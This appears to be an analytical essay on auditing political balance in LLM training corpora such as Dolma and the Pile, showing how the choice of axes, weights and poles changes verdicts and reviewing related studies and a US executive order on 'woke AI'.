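The methods are more useful for finding contrasts than for measuring balance. They show which differences in wording are large in a collection without needing labeled documents, and that can reveal an issue the auditor hadn't thought of. An auditor could also count stances instead of words. Däubler and Benoit applied a version of Wordfish to the Manifesto Project's categories, so that the data determined how each category related to left and right. Doing the same with counts of stances by website would avoid the mistake with *Jacobin*,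 because support for socialism and opposition to it would be counted separately. People would still have to choose the list of stances, but running a word-based model on the same pages could expose gaps in it. For example, a list built around taxes and abortion would miss a contrast involving military spending and Venezuela, which was the largest one for some of the newspapers.

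## How balanced does the same corpus look on each choice of axes?

An auditor with counts of stances can total them under different axes and see how much the result changes while the documents and labels stay the same. Ceron and colleagues published such counts for four corpora (Dolma, Dolmino, RefinedWeb and the Pile), giving the number of documents that support and oppose each of their eight issues. The totals and ratios below are calculated from those counts and do not appear in their paper.

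The published column labels show that Dolma and Dolmino here are the versions used to train OLMo 2, not the newer Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3. Ceron and colleagues chose the poles.

### Economic and social totals

Three of the eight issues are clearly economic: the welfare state, liberal economic policy (free markets) and restrictive financial policy. Three more fit the usual social axis: liberal society, law and order, and migration. The environment and foreign policy have no agreed place on either axis, so these totals exclude them.

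In Dolma, 1,427 documents support the welfare state, 2,134 oppose free markets and 1,289 oppose financial restraint, for a total of 4,850 left-wing economic stances. The opposite stances number 438, 681 and 363, for a total of 1,482. The left/right ratio on the economic axis is 3.27. On the social issues, there are 4,219 + 1,774 + 588 = 6,581 left-wing stances and 1,137 + 1,310 + 413 = 2,860 right-wing stances, a ratio of 2.30.

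| Corpus | Economic left | Economic right | Economic ratio | Social left | Social right | Social ratio | Ratio for all six issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 4,850 | 1,482 | 3.27 | 6,581 | 2,860 | 2.30 | 2.63 |
| Dolmino | 5,007 | 2,245 | 2.23 | 5,441 | 2,067 | 2.63 | 2.42 |
| RefinedWeb | 2,500 | 994 | 2.52 | 3,243 | 1,580 | 2.05 | 2.23 |
| The Pile | 3,697 | 1,436 | 2.57 | 4,798 | 2,486 | 1.93 | 2.17 |

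Dolmino is the most balanced of the four corpora on the economic axis and the least balanced on the social one. On a left–right scale that adds up all six issues, it is the third most balanced. The choice of axis therefore changes which of OLMo 2's two corpora looks more balanced, with Dolmino ahead on the economic axis and Dolma ahead on the social one.

Ceron and colleagues' left and right labels for whole documents put Dolmino further left than Dolma, with left-to-right ratios of 3.12 and 2.75. But adding the six issues together puts Dolma further left.

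### How secure is the change in ranking?

Sampling error is too small to explain the differences between Dolma and Dolmino. If every stance came from a different document, the 95% intervals on the economic axis would be about 3.09 to 3.47 for Dolma and 2.12 to 2.34 for Dolmino. On the social axis, they would be about 2.20 to 2.40 for Dolma and 2.50 to 2.77 for Dolmino.

But one document can count under several issues. A page that attacks both welfare cuts and privatisation adds two left-wing economic stances, so the stances counted are not all independent evidence. At worst, every document would take the same side on all three issues of an axis, and the standard errors would be larger by a factor of √3 (about 1.7). Both differences between Dolma and Dolmino would still be statistically significant, but Dolmino's smaller lead over RefinedWeb on the economic axis would not be.

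Labelling errors are a bigger problem on the social axis. The left share of social stances is 69.7% in Dolma and 72.5% in Dolmino, a gap of less than three percentage points. In Ceron and colleagues' tests, between 14% and 31% of the models' labels were wrong, depending on the issue. Identical errors at identical rates in both corpora would mostly shrink the gap rather than reverse it. But the developers filtered Dolmino more strictly, so it contains a different mix of text and its error rates may differ, and a difference of a few points would be enough to close the gap. The economic gap is larger, at 76.6% against 69.0%, so labelling errors are less likely to explain it.

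The ranking depends most on how the issues are grouped. If environmental protection goes on the economic axis, the economic ratios become 3.42 for Dolma, 2.74 for Dolmino, 2.76 for RefinedWeb and 2.72 for the Pile. Dolmino loses its lead and is practically tied with RefinedWeb and the Pile.

An auditor could also score law and order separately from the social axis, as one of the chatbot studies did with attitudes to state power. The social ratios are then 3.10, 2.87, 2.66 and 2.40, in the same order, so Dolma replaces Dolmino as the least balanced corpus. With both changes, Dolma is furthest left on each axis and Dolmino is no longer at either extreme. Dolmino therefore moves from most balanced to least balanced under one ordinary grouping of the issues, but not under some others.

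### Near balance on the protection–freedom axis

The same six issues can also form the protection–freedom axis, which Malka and colleagues found in survey answers. Left-wing economic and right-wing social stances count towards protection, and the opposite stances count towards freedom. Dolma contains 4,850 + 2,860 = 7,710 stances for protection and 1,482 + 6,581 = 8,063 for freedom.

| Corpus | Economic left minus right | Social left minus right | Freedom | Protection | Freedom/protection ratio |
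|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 3,368 | 3,721 | 8,063 | 7,710 | 1.05 |
| Dolmino | 2,762 | 3,374 | 7,686 | 7,074 | 1.09 |
| RefinedWeb | 1,506 | 1,663 | 4,237 | 4,080 | 1.04 |
| The Pile | 2,261 | 2,312 | 6,234 | 6,183 | 1.01 |

All four corpora now look almost perfectly balanced, although they have more than two left-wing stances for every right-wing one. This is because the corpora lean left on both axes, and the new axis counts the two leans in opposite directions. In Dolma, the economic lean puts 3,368 extra stances on the protection side, and the social lean puts 3,721 extra on the freedom side. These mostly cancel, leaving freedom ahead by only 353.

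A ratio near 1 on this axis doesn't mean that people who want protection and people who want freedom are equally represented. If every document in a corpus supported both a larger welfare state and gay rights, each document would add one stance to each side. The ratio would be exactly 1, even though no document held either of the combinations the axis is named for.

The small lead for freedom also depends on the grouping. If support for environmental regulation counts towards protection, protection leads in all four corpora, by 1.09 to 1 in Dolma and 1.18 to 1 in Dolmino.

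### Changing the weights or reversing the poles

An auditor can change an axis by weighting issues differently or by swapping their poles. The left share of stances on each issue, where 50% is balanced, shows that these changes have very different effects on the four corpora.

| Issue | Dolma | Dolmino | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare state | 76.5% | 65.4% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
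| Liberal economic policy | 75.8% | 70.3% | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Restrictive financial policy | 78.0% | 70.0% | 70.6% | 73.5% |
| Liberal society | 78.8% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 75.3% |
| Law and order | 57.5% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 57.9% |
| Migration | 58.7% | 63.5% | 54.5% | 53.7% |
| Open foreign policy | 61.7% | 65.3% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| Environmental protection | 80.1% | 82.7% | 79.5% | 77.2% |
| Average | 70.9% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 67.2% |

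All 32 shares are above 50%, so any weighted average of them is too, as long as no weight is negative. Reweighting the issues therefore can't remove the lean. For the Pile, the left-to-right ratio ranges from 1.16, if migration gets all the weight, to 3.39, if the environment does. The lean on migration is the least certain, because the Pile has only 533 stances on the left and 459 on the right, and a modest labelling error could erase the difference.

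The same reasoning applies to comparisons between corpora. In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) studied indices such as the Human Development Index, which combines measures of health, education and living standards into one number. They proved that one case ranks at least as high as another under every set of non-negative weights if and only if it scores at least as high on every measure.

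If the first case scores at least as high on every measure, no weighted sum of the scores with non-negative weights can put it behind. If it scores lower on even one measure, giving that measure all the weight puts it behind.

The four corpora make six pairs, and only one passes this test. Dolma has a higher left share than RefinedWeb on every issue, so it leans further left however an auditor weights the issues. However, three of the eight gaps are under one percentage point, which is within sampling error. For each of the other five pairs, which corpus leans further left depends on the weights.

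Some of these rankings are much more fragile than others. Foster and colleagues measure this by mixing the original weights with a different set and finding how much of the different set a ranking can survive. If *A* is the lead under the original weights and *B* is the largest lead that the other case has on any single measure, the ranking survives every mixture in which the share of new weights is no more than

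A / (A + B).

With equal weights, Dolma's average left share is 0.64 percentage points above Dolmino's. Dolmino's largest lead on any axis is 11.2 points, on law and order. The ranking therefore reverses once the law-and-order score makes up more than 0.64/(0.64 + 11.2), or about 5%, of a mix with the equal-weight average. This means raising the weight on law and order from 12.5% to just over 17% and shrinking the others in proportion. Dolma's lead over the Pile is much less sensitive to the weights, and reversing it would require putting about 92% of the weight on law and order.

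Reversing a pole is the same as giving an issue a negative weight, so the guarantee no longer holds. The protection–freedom axis reverses all three economic issues, which is why it can bring the totals so close to balance.

Reversing individual poles can do the same. Across all eight issues, Dolma has 13,803 left-wing stances and 5,252 right-wing ones, a ratio of 2.63. There is at least some precedent for reversing three of the poles. RILE puts free trade (part of open foreign policy) and human rights (part of liberal society) on the right, and the earlier version of Ceron and colleagues' study assigned restrictive financial policy to neither the left nor the right.

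Reversing foreign policy and financial policy lowers the ratio to 1.93. Reversing liberal society as well lowers it to 0.99 (9,470 to 9,585). The precedent for reversing liberal society is weak, because the issue also covers gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, which few people would put on the right. But an auditor who reversed all three would report that Dolma was balanced, based on the same documents and labels.

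### An axis that gives zero

If a corpus has an average position on two or more dimensions, there is always some axis on which that average scores zero, however far left or right it lies. The near balance on the protection–freedom axis is an example of this.

Take an average position with an economic score of *e* and a social score of *s*. Let the weight on the economic score be *s* and the weight on the social score be −*e*. The total is

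s × e + (−e) × s = 0.

If *e* and *s* are both zero, any weights work. With more than two dimensions, the auditor can use these weights on two of them and give the rest a weight of zero, so the result holds for two or more dimensions.

If each left-wing stance in Dolma counts as −1 and each right-wing stance as +1, the average economic stance is −0.53 and the average social stance is −0.39. On an axis that weights economic stance by 0.39 and social stance by −0.53, the corpus's average is 0.39 × (−0.53) + (−0.53) × (−0.39) = 0. The weights need opposite signs because both averages are negative.

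A corpus that is left on one axis and right on the other is easier to balance. The chatbot users described earlier averaged −0.25 on the economy and +0.21 on social questions. Weighting the economic score by 0.21 and the social score by 0.25 brings their combined average to zero. Both weights are positive, so without reversing either axis, an auditor could use this as an ordinary left–right scale that counts social questions slightly more.

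More issues give the auditor more freedom. With eight issues, the auditor chooses eight weights, and requiring each of four corpora to score zero imposes only four equations. These equations always have a solution in which some weights are not zero, so some axis gives Dolma, Dolmino, RefinedWeb and the Pile each an average of exactly zero. Some of the weights would have to be negative, and they might make no political sense. Finding an axis on which a corpus balances is therefore not evidence that the corpus is balanced.

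An average of zero doesn't imply a left/right ratio of 1. Three documents at −1 and one at +3 average zero, but their ratio is 3. The proof concerns averages, but it still shows that an auditor can make a lean disappear from a common summary of a corpus.

### How much text each issue gets

The ratios in the first table pool the stances, so an issue with many documents counts for more than one with few. The alternative is to give each issue the same weight. In Dolma, the left shares of the three social issues are 78.8%, 57.5% and 58.7%. Their average is 65.0%, which leaves 35.0% on the right and gives a ratio of 1.86, compared with 2.30 when the stances are pooled. (Averaging the logarithms of the ratios, in the spirit of the scale that Lowe and colleagues proposed for manifestos, gives 1.93.)

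| Corpus | Economic, pooled | Economic, equal | Social, pooled | Social, equal | Freedom/protection, pooled | Freedom/protection, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 3.27 | 3.31 | 2.30 | 1.86 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Dolmino | 2.23 | 2.18 | 2.63 | 2.27 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| RefinedWeb | 2.52 | 2.45 | 2.05 | 1.66 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| The Pile | 2.57 | 2.54 | 1.93 | 1.65 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The economic ratios barely change, because the three economic issues lean left by similar amounts within each corpus. The social ratios fall in all four corpora. Liberal society leans much further left than migration in each corpus and supplies between 49% and 59% of the social stances, so it dominates the pooled total. Dolmino is the most balanced corpus on the economy and the least balanced on social questions under both methods.

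On the protection–freedom axis, the change in weighting matters more. With equal weights, protection leads in Dolma, RefinedWeb and the Pile. Dolma, for instance, leans further left on the average economic issue than on the average social one, but it contains 9,441 social stances and 6,332 economic ones. The pooled totals in the earlier table were close partly because the larger volume of social text made up for its weaker lean.

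Pooling makes sense for an auditor who wants to know what text a model is trained on, since Dolma contains far more text on civil rights than on migration. Even then, document counts only approximate this, because a long report and a short post each count once. Equal weights suit an auditor who wants to know how opinion divides on a typical issue, but the result depends on what counts as one issue. If Ceron and colleagues had split liberal society into civil rights, gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, each with the same lean as the whole, Dolma's equally weighted social ratio would be 2.39 instead of 1.86.

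### Balance on each axis and balance of combinations

As an earlier example showed, separate economic and social ratios can hide how positions combine. The combined axes can hide this too. Suppose two corpora each contain 100 documents, all of which take both an economic and a social position. In corpus A, the economic and social positions always go together, while in corpus B every combination is equally common.

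| Position | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left, social left | 50 | 25 |
| Economic left, social right | 0 | 25 |
| Economic right, social left | 0 | 25 |
| Economic right, social right | 50 | 25 |

Both corpora have a ratio of 1 on each axis. Adding up stances on the left–right scale or the protection–freedom axis also gives a ratio of 1 for both. But a quarter of the documents in corpus B combine economically left and socially right positions, as the Polish column does, while none in corpus A do.

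Scoring whole documents would reveal the difference, as long as the auditor reports how many score zero. On the protection–freedom axis, all 100 documents in corpus A and 50 in corpus B score zero. On the left–right scale, no documents in corpus A score zero, but 50 in corpus B do.

Ceron and colleagues' published counts aren't enough to tell which of these Dolma resembles. About 77% of its economic stances and 70% of its social stances are left-wing. Even if every document took exactly one position on each axis, the share left-wing on both could be anywhere from 46% to 70%, and the share with the Polish column's combination, left-wing on economic issues and right-wing on social ones, could be anywhere from 7% to 30%.

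Labels for individual documents would narrow this down, because an auditor could count the combinations directly in a table, with an extra row and column for documents that don't address one axis.

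## Can a choice of axes be justified without assuming its conclusion?

The same counts of stances can make a corpus look left-leaning or almost balanced, depending on the axis. A sceptic can turn this into a general argument against political audits:

1. Whether a corpus counts as balanced depends on the axis.
2. To choose an axis, an auditor has to judge which disagreements matter and which positions belong together.
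3. People dispute those judgements on political grounds.
4. So a verdict of balance rests on a disputed political judgement.

The fourth statement follows if the first three are true, but it is weaker than the charge that an auditor has assumed the answer. A poverty rate depends on a poverty line, which politicians argue about, but nobody can work out the rate from the line alone. Similarly, an auditor who picks eight issues and then counts stances can still be surprised by the result. The audit is strictly circular only if the auditor sees the counts first and picks an axis to suit them. Publishing the axis before labelling any documents prevents that, but people can still dispute the axis.

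Premise 1 also has exceptions. Dolma leans further left than RefinedWeb on all eight of Ceron and colleagues' issues, so reweighting those issues can't reverse the comparison. But a different list of issues could reverse it, so most people who defend an axis dispute premise 2 or 3 instead.

### Convention

Ceron and colleagues admit that a left–right axis simplifies politics, but defend it as "well-established in political science". This is a reply to premise 3. If researchers have already settled on an axis, an auditor who adopts it isn't taking a political side. Using a conventional axis also makes audits comparable and stops auditors from tailoring the axis to a corpus.

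An auditor who adopts a convention also adopts the judgement of whoever set it. The American left–right scale reflects American party coalitions, and a Polish auditor has no obvious reason to use it. Conventions also conflict, as those of the Manifesto Project and Ceron and colleagues do over free trade. An auditor has to choose between them, and that choice is open to the same dispute.

Conventional methods can also agree without supporting the axis they share. To check their classifier, Ceron and colleagues counted news articles in three of their corpora by the political leaning of the outlet that published them. This count also leaned left, which is good evidence that the lean isn't an artifact of the classifier. But both methods sort text into left and right, so their agreement can't show that these are appropriate categories.

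### Letting the data choose

Another reply, to premise 2, is that the auditor doesn't have to judge which positions belong together, because statistical methods can find the axis along which documents or people differ most. Axes learned from word counts use this approach, and an auditor can also apply it to stances.

The main axis, meaning the one that captures the most variance in people's answers, depends on which questions are on the list, so choosing the list involves a judgement about which disagreements matter. Suppose a list has four social questions and two economic ones. Answers to each question have a variance of 1, and the correlation between answers to any two questions is 0.4 if they are on the same subject and 0 otherwise. The best axis for a group of k questions on one subject then captures a variance of 1 + 0.4(k − 1). That is 2.2 for the social questions and 1.4 for the economic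 ones, so the main axis is purely social. If the list instead has two social questions and four economic ones, the main axis is purely economic, even though nobody's opinions have changed.

A worse problem for an audit is that the method leaves out any issue on which the whole corpus agrees. If every document supports a larger welfare state, stances on welfare don't vary, so the method gives welfare a weight of zero. An auditor can avoid this by deriving the axis from a survey instead, but then has to choose whom to survey.

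### Fitting the axis to users

One answer is to survey the model's users and group positions the way they do. This is a reply to premise 3, because the users then make the judgement. The approach seems reasonable for a product sold in one country.

Basing the axes on users' views works less well for a model with users in many countries. Suppose half the users live in a country where economic and social conservatism have a correlation of +0.3, and half live in one where the correlation is −0.3. If the two groups have the same averages and spread, the correlation across all users is 0, which describes neither country. The auditor must also decide whether someone who uses the model all day counts more than someone who uses it once a month. With an open model such as OLMo, which anyone can download, the developers may not know who the users are.

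Who uses the model also depends partly on the model. If its politics put some people off, they leave, and auditors who survey the users next treat the remaining range of opinion as the whole range.

### Choosing the axis that predicts the model

Developers care about the politics of a corpus largely because it may affect the model, so they could choose the axis that best predicts how a trained model behaves. This is another reply to premise 2, since a fact about models would replace the auditor's judgement.

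Existing correlations between corpora and models are a limited basis for justifying a choice of axes. Ceron and colleagues' average of 0.88 includes 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model and Dolma 3, but only 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile. The Pythia result isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and Pythia gave many invalid answers. The highest figure, 0.96, is for the data used after pretraining to teach OLMo 3 to follow instructions, but Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between their models' positions and post-training data.

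These studies compare a corpus and a model one issue at a time. To justify an axis, an auditor would also need evidence that text about one issue changes a model's answers on another. Two studies from 2026 looked for this effect.

### Training a model on one-sided economics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, one with right-leaning answers, one with left-leaning answers and one with balanced answers. All the answers were in dry academic prose and kept to economics. The researchers then asked each version about ten other subjects, and GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

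The table gives the change from the original model for four of the subjects and the average for all ten. Negative numbers are shifts to the right.

| Subject | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
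| Average of ten subjects | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |

Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma-3, at −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.09 for left-leaning. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data also shrank the effect, reducing the average leftward shift in GPT-4.1 to 0.10 and the rightward shift to 0.02.

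These scores partly presuppose what an auditor would want to prove with them. The scoring model can record that an answer on criminal justice has moved right only if it already classifies some answers as right-wing. A second test avoided this by comparing each model's answers to 1,506 survey questions with those of real Democrats and Republicans. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the original GPT-4.1 was 0.047 closer to Democrats. Training on right-leaning economics reduced this gap to 0.008, and training on left-leaning economics raised it to 0.072. On a 2020 survey about guns, which the training text didn't cover, the version trained on left-leaning economics was 0.21 closer to Democrats, while the right-leaning version was 0.03 closer to Republicans. Nobody had to decide which answers were left-wing, so this is the best evidence in the study that GPT-4.1 connects economic positions to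 others in roughly the way American parties do.

The same test helps explain why training on balanced economics text moved GPT-4.1 to the right. The model was still closer to Democrats afterward, but by 0.034 instead of 0.047. Balanced text can shift a model to the right because the model started on the left. The Gemma-3 result is harder to explain, because balanced answers moved its score slightly further right (−0.060) than right-leaning answers did (−0.039).

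The connection also isn't symmetrical, although an axis implies that its two directions are mirror images. When Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the prompt instead of training the model on them, left-leaning examples produced an average shift of +0.15, about three quarters of the effect of training, but right-leaning examples produced a shift of only −0.01.

Some of the effect may be word association. When Graham and colleagues asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, the original model chose right 44.5% of the time. Training on right-leaning economics raised this to 49.0%, and training on left-leaning economics lowered it to 36.1%. Economic views have no bearing on which way to turn at a fork, so the training must have affected the words "left" and "right", or something close to them.

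### Asking models for unusual combinations

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) changed only the instructions given before a conversation, telling seven commercial models to adopt political personas and answer 70 questionnaire items. The questionnaire has four axes: economic, diplomatic, government (liberty to authority) and society (progress to tradition). The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, while differences between models accounted for less than 3% on each. Most of the models' positions were therefore easy to change.

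In a follow-up experiment, seven models were given personas that each combined an economic position with a social one. One persona, "The Faithful Distributist", combined left-wing economics with traditional values, like the Polish column. Another combined free markets with social progress, and the other two were the conventional combinations. On scales from 0 to 100, all seven models came 5.8 to 12.9 points closer to the conventional corners than to the unconventional ones.

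In another follow-up, the personas specified economic and government positions but left out society, and the society scores still moved, with a range of 32 to 62 points depending on the model. The authoritarian-right persona moved every model into the traditional half of the scale, but the authoritarian-left persona left them all in the progressive half. In post-communist party systems, the economic left is often traditional as well as authoritarian, so the models' pattern looks more Western. However, all seven models started in the progressive half, so the authoritarian-left persona may simply have failed to move them out of it.

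Bućan and colleagues can't tell whether the models or the questionnaire produced these patterns, because many items count towards more than one axis. In the extreme case, where every answer that moved the economic score one point to the left also moved the society score one point towards progress, the two scores would always match, and even a human Faithful Distributist would appear to hold conventional views. The researchers have published the weights for every item, so someone could calculate how close any set of answers can get to each corner, and therefore how much of the gap the questionnaire forces. Until then, the follow-ups are only weak evidence that models bundle positions.

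### Why a model's bundle isn't a fair standard

Together, the studies make it fairly likely that at least some models connect economic and social positions in the way familiar from American politics. This is useful for a developer to know because, if one-sided text about taxes can change a model's answers about policing, an audit of economic text is also relevant to the model's social positions.

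But the connection doesn't make the axis fair. Models presumably learned it from their training text, so an auditor who used it to judge that text would be judging the corpus by a standard derived from the corpus. If most writers on the web had combined support for gun rights with support for public healthcare, models would probably connect those positions too, and the most predictive axis would put them at the same end.

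Prediction also requires the judgement in premise 2, because an auditor has to decide which of the model's answers matter. The axis that best predicts its answers about abortion may predict its answers about trade poorly.

### Asking opponents to agree

If people on opposing sides accept the same axis, premise 3 looks much weaker. Such agreement is fairly realistic, since people who disagree about gun control usually agree on which party supports it and could therefore assign the axis's poles. They are more likely to argue about which issues to include and how much weight to give each. An auditor could ask them to settle this before anyone sees the results, so that neither side can insist on an axis that favours it.

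To choose a panel of political opponents to approve the axes, the auditor already needs some idea of the relevant disagreements, which the panel was supposed to supply. A panel of Democrats and Republicans would probably approve a scale running from Democrats to Republicans, but might leave out D'Alonzo and Tegmark's establishment axis, which a panel of socialists, libertarians, nationalists and greens might consider essential.

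An axis that both Democrats and Republicans accept is good for settling arguments between them, but that doesn't mean anyone else should accept it.

### Making a smaller claim

An auditor can also accept all three premises and avoid the conclusion by not giving a general verdict. Anyone who accepts the labels can accept that Dolma has 2.63 left-wing stances for every right-wing one on six named issues, provided the auditor states which side of each issue counts as left-wing and which as right-wing. A reader who would assign the sides differently can recalculate the ratio.

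Bućan and colleagues use their questionnaire only as a fixed instrument for measuring how far models move, not as a theory of ideology or a guide to where a model really stands. A developer building a tool to compare German party programmes could make a similarly limited case for an axis built from German party positions.

This approach takes its purpose as given. Few people will object to the axis if the purpose is to compare German parties, but if it is to treat all citizens fairly, people will again argue about which disagreements matter. Readers can also miss the conditions attached to a result. Ceron and colleagues discuss the limits of their axis at some length, but their abstract describes training datasets as "systematically skewed towards left-leaning content", and many people will read only the abstract.

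### A disputed concept or a bad measure?

Critics of an audit may object to its definition of left and right or to the way it measured them. Political scientists have a standard way of separating these objections. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels: the background concept (all the meanings people give it), the systematised concept (the specific definition a researcher adopts), the indicators, and the scores. A measure is valid if its indicators and scores capture the definition the researcher adopted, and whether that definition was the right one is a separate question.

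In Ceron and colleagues' audit of whole documents, "political leaning" is the background concept. The list of left-wing and right-wing positions in the prompt is the definition, the model's labels are the indicators, and the counts are the scores.

On a test set of news articles, their classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which it often labelled neutral. The published ratio for Dolma 3 is 1.77 left-labelled documents for every right-labelled one. If the same error rates held there, the corrected ratio would be about 2.3, while error rates from a smaller set of web documents would give about 2.2. The true correction is uncertain because political text is much rarer in Dolma 3 than in either test set. But a socialist and a conservative could agree that missing a larger share of one side's documents is an error, and on how to fix it.

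Liu and colleagues decided that support for individual rights belongs on the right. Better classifiers won't settle whether they were correct, because the dispute is about the definition.

Jacobs and Wallach (2021) make a similar distinction in *Measurement and Fairness*, a paper on bias in computer systems. They argue that some apparent disagreements about how to measure fairness are really disagreements about what fairness is. Researchers who confuse the two can end up improving a measure when its critics reject the definition behind it.

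The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that some concepts would always cause such disagreements. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he gave art, democracy and social justice as examples. These concepts express approval and have several parts, which people rank differently. Two people might value democracy, but one cares most about elections and the other about equality. Gallie thought they could argue reasonably, with evidence, and still never reach a definition that everyone had to accept.

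Political balance has these features too. Calling a corpus balanced usually expresses approval, and the idea combines a choice of issues, their weights and a centre. But Gallie also required rival users of a concept to look back to an example they all accept. Otherwise they may just be using one word for different things. It's hard to think of a corpus that everyone agrees is balanced.

Some disputes about balance may therefore be partly about wording. A corpus can be balanced between Democrats and Republicans but not between European party families, or the reverse. Saying which groups a corpus is balanced between removes the confusion and lets people argue openly about which kind of balance it ought to have.

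### Documentation or approximate neutrality?

Researchers who agree that perfect neutrality is unattainable can still disagree about what developers should do. Ceron and colleagues write that neutrality "might be an unreachable goal". They want developers to document the composition of their data, so that people can trace a model's behaviour back to it and make informed decisions about using the model.

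In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) also argue that AI cannot be perfectly neutral, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. But they consider approximations practical and worthwhile, and describe eight methods for achieving them at the level of a model's individual outputs, a whole system, or the wider ecosystem of AI systems.

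The argument for approximating neutrality is that developers have to filter and mix their data somehow, and a report on the result doesn't show which mixture to prefer. But calling one corpus "closer to neutral" than another requires a measure of distance. Dolmino is closer than Dolma to an even split on economic issues but further from one on social issues, so a developer can't say which is more neutral overall without weighting the issues.

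The weights given to the issues don't matter when one corpus is closer than another to an even split on every issue. In the published counts, RefinedWeb is closer than Dolma on all of them. Reversing the poles wouldn't change this, because 60 to 40 is as far from even as 40 to 60. In such cases, approximate neutrality has a clear meaning, provided people accept the list of issues and agree that an even split is the ideal.

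A developer who documents a corpus with only a left/right ratio has chosen the axis for everyone else. Publishing counts for each issue leaves more of that choice to readers.

### A standard set by the US government

A government can also settle the question by authority. The White House's *Executive Order 14319—Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), explains truth-seeking in terms of historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

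Neither principle gives an auditor an axis. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. That identifies one position to avoid on one group of issues, a position most Americans would place on the left. It doesn't help an auditor decide what a neutral answer about taxes would be, or how much weight to give taxes.

The order is also a poor fit for pretraining corpora. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs. An unintended lean that a corpus picked up from the web may not count as a violation. It is less clear what would happen if a developer learned about the lean from an audit and decided to keep it.

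The government was still implementing the order in October 2026. The Office of Management and Budget issued its instructions on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts for language models must include the requirements, and an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, 2026). National security systems are exempt, though the instructions encourage agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. According to *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026), agencies should also avoid making vendors disclose model weights, the numbers that training produces. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers guidance on the two principles (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). The guidance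 includes standard wording for contracts and for the documents that vendors must provide.

An official standard has advantages, since vendors know whose decision counts and voters can remove the president who made it. But the order doesn't make the underlying judgement any less political. A later president could revoke the order or name a different ideology, and the same legal authority could support a definition of neutrality that favoured the government's own policies.

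Jacobs and Wallach argue that researchers should judge a measure partly by the consequences of using it. Once a vendor can lose a contract over a finding of bias, it has a reason to prefer whichever axis makes its model look neutral, and the order doesn't specify which axis to use.
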